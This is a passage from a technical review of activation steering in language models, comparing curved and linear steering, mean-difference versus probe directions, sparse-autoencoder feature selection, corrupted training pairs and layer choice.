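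A high ratio is not clear evidence of a curve. The learned distance grows where the autoencoders disagree, and they tend to disagree where data are sparse, so two straight clusters with a gap between them could give a high ratio. The straight-line distance is also measured in the compressed space, while the learned distance reflects lengths in activation space. If the decoder tripled every distance, the ratio would be 3 even for a flat surface.

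In a test on artificial data, Raval and colleagues placed two classes on spheres of known curvature. Linear and Curveball steering performed similarly at low curvature, but at high curvature Curveball stayed about three times closer to the surface than linear steering did. However, the radius shrank from 100 to 0.5 as the curvature increased, while the steering strengths still ranged from 0 to 20, so the test does not separate the effect of curvature from that of a push much larger than the sphere.

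The next table shows results on two small language models. The first four rows give the largest increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. The remaining rows give the increase in a language model's score for the trait, out of 100.

| Behaviour or trait | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B: linear | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
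| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in 5, and tied in 1. Curveball's advantage was clearest on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended text from Llama, linear steering was better for three of the four traits, by a wide margin for humour and rudeness.

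Both methods used the same examples, models and layers, but the table does not match them by the length of the push or by damage to the text. A strength of 1 in the kernel space can be a very different length in the original space. The linear pushes may have been too weak, since they had tiny effects on Phi's multiple-choice answers, while Raj found much larger average effects after tuning the layer and strength on models about twice as large. Curveball also has more settings to choose, including the kernel's degree and the number of components. A fairer comparison would tune both methods equally on one set of questions and test them on another.

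### Different directions in different regions

Raval and colleagues also looked for regions of activation space that need different steering vectors. They took Llama's activations on questions about accepting correction, clustered the ones without the behaviour and calculated a separate mean difference for each cluster. These vectors differed substantially from the overall mean difference and themselves formed groups. Small pushes in the kernel space also produced several distinct groups of directions when converted back to activation space.

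This could explain some of the variation between inputs that Tan and colleagues found, because an overall mean difference averages across regions and may point the wrong way in some of them.

But the clustering itself can create such differences. Suppose activations with and without the behaviour differ by 1 along a single direction, and both also vary along an unrelated axis. If a cluster contains only "without" activations at −1 on that axis, and their partners average 0, its mean difference will include an extra +1 along it, while that of a cluster at +1 will include an extra −1. The two vectors then point in different directions, even though the behaviour has a single direction. This artefact shrinks as the members of each pair become more similar on the unrelated axis.

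Raval and colleagues inferred that clusters need separate vectors from the directions of the clusters' vectors. A more direct test would be to steer new inputs with their own cluster's vector and compare the results with those from the overall vector. Their example also weakens the case that adapting to regions helps, because it comes from the one multiple-choice behaviour on which linear steering beat Curveball in Llama.

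### Personas and traits

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, studied personas, a less orderly set of concepts than days or months. They gave about 2,000 personas, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict, to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the average activation for each persona. They connected neighbouring personas in a network and measured distances along its links. They also rescaled directions so that differences along common types of variation counted for less than equally large differences along rare ones.

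They then tested whether each distance placed a persona closer to one that behaved similarly than to one that behaved very differently. Chance is 50%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates were:

| Treatment of directions | Straight-line distance | Distance through the network |
|---|---|---|
| All count equally | 62.1% | 65.8% |
| Rescaled | 64.3% | 68.2% |

Following the network added nearly 4 percentage points, and rescaling added just over 2. Rescaling every direction by a fixed amount is a linear operation, so when ordinary distance fails, that doesn't always indicate curvature.

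Xu, Xu and Wu also steered between pairs of personas. For the quarter of pairs whose network path departed most from a straight line, following that path raised a measure of consistency between answers from 0.58 to 0.72 on Llama. Rotating between the two personas, which avoids the loss of length at a straight line's midpoint, achieved only 0.60, so following regions with real data helped more than preserving length. As expected, the methods performed similarly for pairs whose network path was almost straight.

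They checked that differences in curvature between types of persona remained when they compared regions with similar data density. Changing the number of neighbours in the network moved the success rates by at most 1.3 percentage points. But a network path must pass through data points, so it can be longer than a straight line even in flat space, especially with only 2,000 points in an estimated 15 to 23 dimensions. Applying the same procedure to flat artificial data of the same size and dimension would show how much of the measured curvature comes from sparse sampling.

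These results support curved paths for personas too, but moving between two personas differs from making a model more honest. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have not tested their method on refusal or sycophancy. Yu and colleagues' nearly straight responses for moral concerns suggest that a single direction can be enough for some traits over a limited range.

Testing manifold steering on a trait such as honesty would require more than an average activation for honest answers and another for dishonest ones. The spline through two points is a straight line, so manifold and linear steering would follow the same path. Fitting a curve would require examples with several known degrees of honesty, or a method such as kernel PCA that infers the curve's shape from variation within the two groups.

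## How much depends on the method used to find the direction?

Even if a concept lies along a straight line in activation space, two methods can find different directions from the same examples. How much this matters depends on the concept, the layer and whether researchers compare the directions at the same level of side effects.

### Three methods, one set of examples

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and both numbers are on average one unit higher in examples with a property than in examples without it. The mean difference is then (1, 1). Within each group, the two numbers vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 0.01.

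The mean difference points from one group's average to the other's, while a linear probe is fitted to find the score that best separates the groups. Here the second number is a far more reliable sign of the property, because the group averages are one unit apart and examples typically differ from their group's average by only 0.1. The best linear probe, called the Fisher discriminant, divides each number's mean difference by its within-group variance. This gives weights of (1, 100), which point almost along the second axis, about 44 degrees from the mean difference.

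Principal component analysis ignores the labels and finds the directions in which the data vary most. With equal numbers of examples in each group, the first principal component is only 13 degrees from the first axis.

The table gives each direction at length one, along with its error rate as a classifier if the numbers follow a normal distribution:

| Method | First number | Second number | Misclassified |
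|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.71 | 16% |
| Probe | 0.01 | 1.00 | Less than 0.0001% |
| First principal component | 0.97 | 0.23 | 27% |

None of the three methods measures how the output responds to a push. The probe's direction steers best if the later layers use only the second number. If they use only the first, pushing along it has about 1% of the best possible effect, even though the probe classifies almost perfectly.

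### The argument for the mean difference

Im and Li start from an idealised case, in which adding the same vector v* to each activation without the property gives its paired activation with the property. The mean difference then recovers v* exactly. Principal component analysis of the differences finds no direction, because identical differences have no variance. Principal component analysis of the activations themselves finds the direction in which they vary most, which may be perpendicular to v*. The weights of a classifier trained by gradient descent initially point roughly along v*, but they can turn away from it during training, and their length may differ from that of v*.

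Their theorem about squared distances holds even if the differences are not identical. But its criterion doesn't include the output, so in the example above (1, 1) is the best vector by that criterion even if the later layers use only one of the two numbers.

In experiments on seven behaviours, steering with the mean difference worked best on multiple-choice questions. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model steered at layer 13, with the best of six multipliers, from 0.5 to 3, chosen for each vector. The average probability of the wanted answer was 71% with the mean difference, 56% with a classifier's weights and 53% with either of two methods based on principal components.

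The vectors differed in length as well as direction, so these results do not isolate the effect of direction. The principal components had length one. Im and Li scaled the classifier's weight vector to the standard deviation of the activations along it, which made it much shorter than the mean difference in the case they plotted. A multiplier of 3 may not make up for the difference in length. The two methods based on principal components also scored within half a percentage point of each other on every behaviour, as would happen if both vectors were too short to change the model's behaviour much.

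The classifier did better in two other tests. On free-text answers, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10, the mean difference had the largest effect on four behaviours and the classifier on three. For accepting correction, reversing the sign of the vector changed the rating by 7.6 points with the classifier and 2.3 with the mean difference.

The other test used only multiple-choice questions on which the unsteered model already preferred the wanted answer. For all seven behaviours, the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier raised it, by 1 to 12 points. Im and Li suggest that the mean difference moves activations without the property towards those with it, and so may not suit activations that already have it. The mean difference's high average therefore includes many inputs on which it makes the wanted answer less likely.

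### From the probe to the mean difference

Comparing two fixed directions cannot show whether something between them would steer better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore tested a continuous family of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, rescaled to length one

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, I is the identity matrix and λ controls how much the covariance counts. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w points along the mean difference. When λ is zero, w is the Fisher discriminant, provided that Σ has an inverse. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per dimension. In the two-number example, τ is 0.505 and the family looks like this:

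| λ | Angle from the mean difference | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44° | Less than 0.001% |
| 0.1τ | 42° | Less than 0.001% |
| τ | 26° | 3% |
| 10τ | 5° | 14% |
| Infinite | 0° | 16% |

The best probe in the example has λ = 0 because the variances are known exactly. In a real model, researchers have to estimate thousands of variances from fewer examples than there are dimensions. Many directions then seem to have no variance, and a probe with a very small λ would rely on them too heavily. A probe with a moderate λ therefore works better on new examples.

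Multiplying the optimal probe's weights by the covariance matrix gives the mean difference. In the example, the result is (1 × 1, 100 × 0.01) = (1, 1). Someone who has only a probe and the covariance of the activations can therefore compute the mean difference before steering.

Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer a little before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of a true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used the beginnings of restaurant and shop reviews and measured the log-odds of positive words against negative ones.

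They compared all directions at the same side effect, so that no direction could appear more effective just by disturbing the model more. They measured the side effect as the average KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For each model and concept, they matched the side effect of a fairly small push along the mean difference. These values were between 0.001 and 0.003. They then estimated each direction's steering effect at the strength that produced the matching side effect.

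In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that worked best as a probe had a λ close to τ. The direction that steered best had a λ between 10τ and 316τ, which put it closer to the mean difference. The best probe scored a random example with the property above a random example without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. On truthfulness, however, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

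### How general is the separation?

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference had no clear effect and the same direction was best for both.

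The criterion for these 59 cases was fairly lenient. For each purpose, Sadeghi and Becker took the best direction and all others within one standard error of it. They counted steering as favouring the mean difference if its set extended further towards the mean difference, even if the two sets overlapped. The sets overlapped in only four of the 59 cases, so a stricter rule would change little. A bigger limitation is that the 60 combinations cover just three models and two concepts, and neighbouring layers of one model are likely to give similar results.

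A simple linear model predicts most of the pattern. It assumes that a push changes the behaviour only through its component along the mean difference. A direction's effect relative to that of the mean difference should then equal the cosine between them, multiplied by how much harder the model can be pushed along that direction within the side-effect budget. Near the probe end, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along the mean difference. Across the 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00.

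The predicted effect sizes were less accurate. At λ = τ on truthfulness, the predicted effects were 38% of the mean difference's effect for Llama and 33% for Gemma, but the measured effects were 21% and 64%. Still, the prediction doesn't use any curvature in the behaviour's response, so a probe can steer poorly simply because it points in the wrong direction.

The pattern was weaker for a third concept, whether the model can answer a factual question correctly. Steering towards "unknown" was meant to make the models say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. On wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, the mean difference raised abstention by 44 percentage points in Llama, and the probe raised it by 32. In Qwen the figures were 30 and 28, and in Gemma both were 18. The probes for this concept had values of λ from 3τ to 32τ, so they were fairly close to the mean difference.

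### Where is the best steering direction?

The best steering direction often differs from the mean difference, but its position is unstable. In the main experiment, the sentiment probe used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a short closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the test with the same text for the probe and the steering prompt. In the truthfulness repeat, they dropped an instruction from the steering prompt.

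The table gives steering effects as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. The best direction was picked on half of the test items and measured on the other half, to avoid choosing and testing a direction on the same data.

| Concept and model | λ = τ: main test | λ = τ: same text | Chosen direction: main test | Chosen direction: same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 21% | 29% | 101% | 104% |
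| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% | 110% | 108% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% | 107% | 187% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 76% | 22% | 131% | 103% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% | 156% | 131% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% | 127% | 99% |

In the main test, a direction between the two ends clearly beat the mean difference on sentiment in all three models. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. For Gemma on truthfulness, the intermediate direction instead gained on the mean difference, mainly because removing the instruction cut the mean difference's effect by two-thirds. In all six cases, the best direction for steering was still nearer the mean difference than the best direction for probing.

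How much the choice of direction matters also depends on the layer. For truthfulness in Qwen, the chosen direction had 1.1 times the effect of the mean difference at layer 14 and 2.4 times at layer 20. However, the mean difference was only a fifth as effective at layer 20 as at layer 14, so the larger ratio does not mean that layer 20 is a good place to steer.

Rotating activations instead of adding a vector also changed which direction worked best. For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, the new best direction was clearly better than the mean difference. But the rotation method sets how far to turn each activation based on its current angle to the direction, and for some directions it changed activations more on the task than on the neutral sentences, so the comparison was not equally fair to all directions.

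Side effects on neutral text may also differ from side effects during the task. Sadeghi and Becker measured changes in likelihoods rather than in the models' answers, so their ranking of directions might not hold for longer outputs or for actions such as tool use.

### Choosing features from a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can also build a steering vector from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many simpler features, each with its own direction. They usually score each feature by how differently it responds to examples with and without the property, then add up the directions of the k highest-scoring features, weighted by each feature's activity.

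Choosing the highest-scoring features does not guarantee a strong steering effect. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four rules for scoring sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. As they increased the number of top-scoring features used from 100 to 1,500, steering success generally rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. In another test, they built 32 sets of features, each combining the 50 highest-scoring features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked between 50th and 150th. Some of these 32 sets steered better than the top 100 features.

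The best of 32 random sets could beat the top 100 by luck, even if the features ranked between 50th and 150th were all equally useful. The result therefore supports the claim that exact rank matters little in this range more than the claim that the scores are uninformative.

Liu and colleagues blame feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one concept among several similar features. Positive sentiment might split into praise for food and praise for films. If most of the training examples were about films, the food feature would get a low score even though steering with it might work just as well. Their method takes high-scoring features and adds others that point in similar directions, giving less weight to the less similar ones.

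The table gives success rates for the unsteered model and for steering with the mean difference, a probe's weights, features scored by their difference in average activity, and those same features plus similar ones. In the "conflict" task, the model must choose between information in the prompt and what it learned in training.

| Model and task | Unsteered | Mean difference | Probe | Features | With similar features |
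|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, conflict | 38.1% | 63.6% | 65.4% | 68.5% | 68.6% |
| Llama, sentiment | 38.2% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 59.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama, less toxic text | 62.8% | 67.9% | 71.4% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| Gemma, conflict | 41.1% | 60.3% | 42.4% | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| Gemma, sentiment | 38.5% | 42.5% | 44.8% | 46.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma, less toxic text | 62.5% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 73.8% | 73.8% |

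Adding similar features helped by up to 4.5 percentage points here, but by about one point or less in four of the six rows. The choice between a feature-based vector and the plain mean difference often mattered more. On Llama sentiment, the feature-based vector's gain over the mean difference may come partly from stronger steering, since its text was also less fluent.

The probe beat the mean difference in four of the six rows, which seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's results. But Liu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal side effects, and they trained their probes instead of calculating them from the covariance. The other two rows are more informative, because the probe barely improved on the unsteered model while the mean difference worked well. A probe's weights can therefore miss a direction that another simple method finds from the same data.

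### Bad training examples

Errors in the training pairs can shorten a steering vector or change its direction, depending on the kind of error. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted the training pairs for six behaviours in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They computed each vector from 800 pairs and kept the layer and steering strength that worked best with clean data.

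Let v be the clean mean difference and f the fraction of corrupted pairs. Simple averages show what to expect:

- Replacing pairs with random text gives roughly (1 − f)v, because the random differences mostly cancel out.
- Swapping the labels gives roughly (1 − 2f)v, because each swapped pair subtracts a difference that it should have added.
- Replacing pairs with examples of another behaviour, whose own vector is u, gives (1 − f)v + fu.

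With 30% corruption, the vector keeps 70% of its length if the corruption is random text and 40% if it is swapped labels, and its direction should hardly change in either case. In the measurements, both kinds of corruption mainly shortened the vector, as expected. A researcher could undo most of this damage by raising the steering strength. Swapped labels should reverse the vector only if more than half of them are wrong, so ordinary labelling mistakes are unlikely to make the mean difference point the wrong way.

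Mixing in examples of another behaviour changes the vector's direction. Anderson and colleagues found a cosine of −0.67 between the vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for resisting correction. If both vectors have length one, replacing 30% of the coordination pairs with resistance pairs turns the coordination vector by about 24 degrees. Its component along the resistance vector changes from −0.67 to −0.17, so steering with it discourages resistance to correction much less. In the experiments, this kind of replacement weakened the intended behaviour and shifted the model towards the other one.

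Steering mostly worked with up to 10% to 20% of the pairs corrupted, whatever the type of corruption, but could get much worse beyond that. A few bad examples are therefore unlikely to explain severe failures. A systematic pattern, such as a writing style that usually accompanies one of the two answers, is more dangerous because it acts like a second behaviour and can be present in every pair. Azizi and colleagues suggested that such a pattern caused their reversed mean differences.

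Replacing the ordinary average with a robust one can help, though most of the robust averages tested did not. The best one finds the central part of the data and gives less weight to points far outside it. It restored most of the lost performance when the bad examples were random text or had swapped labels, and usually when they came from a second behaviour whose vector pointed away from the first. It was less reliable when the two behaviours had similar vectors, since the bad examples then lie close to the good ones.

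### Directions trained for a large effect

A researcher can train a direction to change the output, rather than rely on averages or class labels alone. This tends to produce a large effect, but because the direction was trained to have that effect, its size is poor evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studied this problem in distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a direction d for a form of activation patching that copies only the component along d from another run's activation. If Δ is the difference between the two runs' activations, the patch adds (d·Δ)d. Training usually adjusts d to make the other run's answer as likely as possible.

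The learned patch often changes the output more than copying the whole activation does. To first order, its effect is (g·d)(d·Δ), where g is the gradient of the output, d is the unit vector along the learned direction, and Δ is the difference between the two activations. For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), copying the whole activation changes the output by 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and g, at 22.5 degrees to each, changes it by about 1.21. Copying the perpendicular component changes it by about −0.21, so the two effects add up to 1.

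Copying the component has a larger effect than copying the whole activation because it moves the activation along the second axis, where the two runs do not differ. If g were (0, 1), copying the whole activation would have no effect, but copying the component at 45 degrees would change the output by 0.5. DAS could then find a direction that appears important even though the difference between the runs has no effect on the output.

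Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions for up to 90 tasks in 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Copying the whole of the last activation before the output reproduces the difference between the two runs exactly. At that activation, the effect of DAS exceeded this true difference in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations, and was typically 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained the direction to match the true difference, from the same starting points, the typical error was 3%, so the training objective causes most of the excess.

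They also tested DAS at 18,221 places inside six small models, and it had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS had a significant positive effect but copying the whole activation did not. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the difference between the two runs' outputs. Preventing the patch from changing the attention weights removed 58% of DAS's total excess over copying the whole activation, so learned directions often work by changing where the model attends.

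The mean difference showed no such inflation overall. Copying the component along it had 0.88 times the effect of copying the whole activation, summed over all places outside one group of tasks. Copying the component along an untrained direction halfway between the mean difference and the average gradient had 2.11 times the effect. A direction can therefore inflate the effect without being trained, but an objective that rewards larger effects pushes training towards directions that do so.

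These experiments copy existing differences between activations, whereas steering adds a vector of any chosen size, so their numerical results do not apply directly to steering. Steering still calls for similar caution, because a vector trained to produce a behaviour may be very useful for control even if it works through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

### Different vectors, similar behaviour

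Other experiments suggest that the choice of direction matters less. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the mean difference with the first principal component for five traits in each of two models, and the two sentiment vectors 123 degrees apart come from this set. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait classifiers' scores for the resulting text never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, which is another reason to suspect that neither vector had much effect where the two point partly in opposite directions.

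In another test, they added random perpendicular directions to the mean difference. With ten such directions per trait, the classifier scores changed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But the added vectors had length one, whatever the length of the mean difference, so some may have been too small to have much effect.

In a separate test, adding a vector perpendicular to the steering vector and of the same length changed Llama's logits 54% to 84% as much as steering did, and Qwen's 85% to 105% as much. These vectors were clearly not in the null space, the set of directions that leave the output unchanged. The classifiers may have missed the changes because they measure one trait and ignore most other differences between texts.

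Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. Geometry alone predicts this, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart. If the model were equally sensitive in all directions, adding the perpendicular vector would change the logits about 71% as much as the replacement would. The measured figures were 67% to 73% in Qwen and 47% to 68% in Llama. Llama's lower figures would be expected if the steering vector's own direction affected the logits more than a random one does.

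The experiments therefore support the claim that different vectors can have similar effects on one trait, but not the stronger claim that their outputs are identical. To first order, the effect of a push on one measure depends only on the push's component along that measure's gradient. Two vectors that are each 61 degrees from the gradient can be 122 degrees apart, and each still has 48% of the best possible effect. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has less than 2%. So many directions can work, but methods can still differ greatly, because one that ignores the output may choose a direction with little effect.

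Two directions can also change a trait equally but have different side effects. Suppose a trait depends only on the first number in the two-number example. Adding the mean difference, (1, 1), or the probe's weights, (1, 100), changes the trait equally, but the probe's weights also move the second number a hundred times as far, which could disrupt anything else that depends on it. Capping the length of the added vector to limit side effects would shrink the probe's weights much more than the mean difference and remove most of their effect on the trait.

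## Can failure be predicted from the concept and the layer?

Steering with a well-chosen direction can still fail if it is applied at the wrong layer. A model completing "Paris is the capital of" works out the answer over many layers, so at an early layer the answer may be absent, or present in a form that the output cannot yet use. If this is why steering fails, measurements made beforehand should show which concepts and layers will respond to it. Researchers have proposed several such measurements, but most of the evidence for them is correlational.

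### Reading a concept through the output matrix

Since every layer writes to the same residual stream, researchers can apply the output matrix, which produces the final logits, to an earlier activation and see which token it favours. This technique is called the logit lens. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa uses it to profile each layer with three measurements:

- Lens accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct token has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary. It requires no training.
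- The probe gap is the gain in accuracy when a small trained MLP corrects the activation first. A large gap means that the layer holds information about the answer that the output matrix cannot read.
- Sensitivity is the average change in the logits per unit of push, over ten small random pushes.

If even the MLP cannot find the answer, Billa expects no steering method to work. If the MLP finds it but the lens does not, the mean difference should fail, although other methods might work. If lens accuracy is high, the mean difference should work.

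On Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, Billa tested arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word transformations and analogies. Lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 on all five tasks and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. The MLP already completed sequences with over 90% accuracy at layer 5. For geography, even at the best layer, the MLP reached 100% accuracy and the lens only 28%.

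Billa takes a large gap as a sign that the model encodes the concept non-linearly. However, a trained linear correction raised lens accuracy for geography at layer 22 from 26% to 70%, so much of the information there is encoded linearly, but along directions that the output matrix does not read.

### Lens accuracy and the effect of steering

To compare concepts fairly, Billa wrote sets of prompts with two possible one-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". The prompts were worded consistently, and each answer had about 22 items. For up to 24 of these concepts, Billa compared the highest lens accuracy at any layer with the largest rise in the target answer's probability under mean-difference steering. The table gives the rank correlations, with the number of concepts in brackets.

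| Model | All concepts | Lens accuracy above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

Many concepts score close to zero on both measures, which raises the correlations in the middle column. Without them, the correlation stays high in three models. In the other two it falls to about 0.5, which is not statistically significant with so few concepts.

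Across tasks that Billa had not matched in this way, the correlation was only 0.18. Billa attributes this to differences in the number of possible answers, the wording and the number of examples. That is plausible, but it means researchers may not be able to use lens accuracy to predict which of two new concepts will be easier to steer, unless the prompts for both follow the same design.

Part of the correlation may come from measuring effects as changes in probability. If lens accuracy is near zero at every layer, the target usually starts with a low probability, and the same shift in log-odds changes a low probability much less than a moderate one. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 1% by only 1.7 percentage points, but raises a probability of 30% by 24 points.

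Lens accuracy on Gemma-2-2B also predicted steering effects on Llama-3.1-8B with a correlation of 0.88, almost as well as Llama's own lens accuracy did. Lens accuracy may therefore depend more on how easy the questions are for models in general than on how a particular model arranges its activations.

Billa proposes that steering works when the output matrix, applied to the steering vector itself, favours the target token. Parity fits this explanation. Its lens accuracy reached 27%, but its steering vector ranked "odd" below more than 13,000 other tokens, and steering changed the target's probability by less than one percentage point. However, if this mechanism fully explained steering, applying the output matrix to the vector should predict the steering effect better than lens accuracy does, but its correlations with that effect were slightly lower, at 0.73 to 0.84.

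### Choosing a layer

Lens accuracy also varies between layers for the same concept. Across 130 combinations of layer and task on Gemma-2-2B, its rank correlation with the steering effect was 0.78. Both tend to rise with depth, and after Billa controlled for layer number, the correlation was 0.51 overall and 0.37 for geography alone, which was not statistically significant. The 0.51 is an ordinary correlation, not a rank correlation, so depth may not account for the whole drop from 0.78. The control also assumes a straight-line relationship with depth, but lens accuracy stays at zero for most of the model and then jumps, so some of the effect of depth may remain.

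The next table shows how many percentage points steering added to the target answer's probability for different ways of choosing the layer. The lens method leaves out the final layer, where its readings are unreliable.

| Task | Best layer | Highest lens accuracy | Second-to-last layer | Most accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.4 |
| Word transformations | 24.4 | 24.3 | 24.3 | Not reported |
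| Analogies | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | Not reported |
| Arithmetic | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| Geography | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

Choosing the layer with the lens worked almost perfectly, but always steering at the second-to-last layer worked nearly as well. Choosing it by probe accuracy worked badly for sequences and geography. Billa reports that the probes were over 93% accurate at every layer, even where steering had no effect. But that accuracy may mean little, because if the probes separated prompts with the target answer from all others, always answering "other" would have scored 98% on sequences.

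In another test, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". On Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 22 made the completions place Big Ben in the heart of Paris, while steering at layer 13 had no effect. This shows that the layer matters, but not that alignment with the output matrix is the reason, because the steering vector and the number of remaining layers also differ between the two layers.

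Later layers transform a steering vector added at a middle layer, so the vector does not have to match the output matrix. In most of the 19 models in the Jacobian-lens experiments, steering at about half depth reliably produced the intended word. If the mean-difference direction fails at a middle layer, another direction may therefore still work there.

Sensitivity predicted the effect about as well as lens accuracy did, with a correlation of −0.71 overall and −0.99 for arithmetic. Billa interprets high sensitivity as a sign of an unstable layer. But activations usually get longer with depth, so a one-unit push changes them proportionally less. Sensitivity may therefore mostly reflect depth, which Billa controlled for only when analyzing lens accuracy.

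Lens accuracy requires a single correct token, so it does not apply directly to honesty or a writing style. For refusal, Billa instead measured how well the refusal direction separated 40 harmful prompts from 40 harmless ones. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this separability was 0.988 out of a perfect 1 at the middle layer, where steering worked well. Across the eight layers that Billa steered, separability correlated with the steering effect at 0.945. Refusal can therefore respond to steering at a depth where factual answers do not, but this result supports separability as a predictor rather than lens accuracy.

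### Agreement and separation in the training data

Braun and colleagues tested class separation on 36 of the multiple-choice datasets that Tan and colleagues found to vary widely in steerability. They steered Llama-2-7B at layer 13, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per dataset.

They measured separation after projecting the training activations onto the steering vector. The discriminability index is

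d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the projected activations with and without the behaviour, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

Their other predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the mean difference. For pairs with differences of (4, 2), (3, 0) and (−1, 1), the cosines with their mean are 1.00, 0.89 and −0.32, so the agreement is 0.53.

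Datasets with higher agreement or better separation had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way, and these correlations were statistically significant. On the six most steerable datasets, steering raised the logit difference by 2.12 to 3.15 on average, depending on the format of the training prompts, and moved 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs the wrong way. On the six least steerable datasets, about half of the inputs moved the wrong way, and the average effect was negative for some formats.

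Braun also divided the average length of the individual differences by the length of their mean. This ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way, and it rises as they cancel out. It was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If the differences in each dataset all had the same length, this would correspond to an agreement of about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable, so even the most steerable behaviours are far from having one shared direction.

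Cancellation also shortens the steering vector. Braun and colleagues mostly used a strength of 1 without rescaling the vectors, so steering tended to be weaker on datasets with low agreement. That could explain some of the difference in average effect, but not why more inputs moved the wrong way.

A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the failures. For most datasets, a steering vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500 pairs, so adding more examples of the same kind would hardly change the vector.

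Changing the format of the training prompts roughly tests whether closer agreement among activation differences makes steering more reliable. The seven formats differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format clearly steered better than the others, and each moved 29% to 43% of inputs the wrong way. Formats with instructions produced activation differences that agreed much more closely, but their vectors did not steer more reliably.

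Higher agreement therefore does not guarantee reliable steering. An instruction may add the same component to every difference, which raises agreement without bringing the vector closer to the direction that controls the behaviour.

The effects of different formats were strongly correlated across datasets, with correlations often above 0.8. Across individual inputs, the correlations varied widely and some were negative. So the format has little effect on how many inputs fail, but it can change which ones do. Agreement and separation describe a whole dataset, so they cannot identify which inputs will fail.

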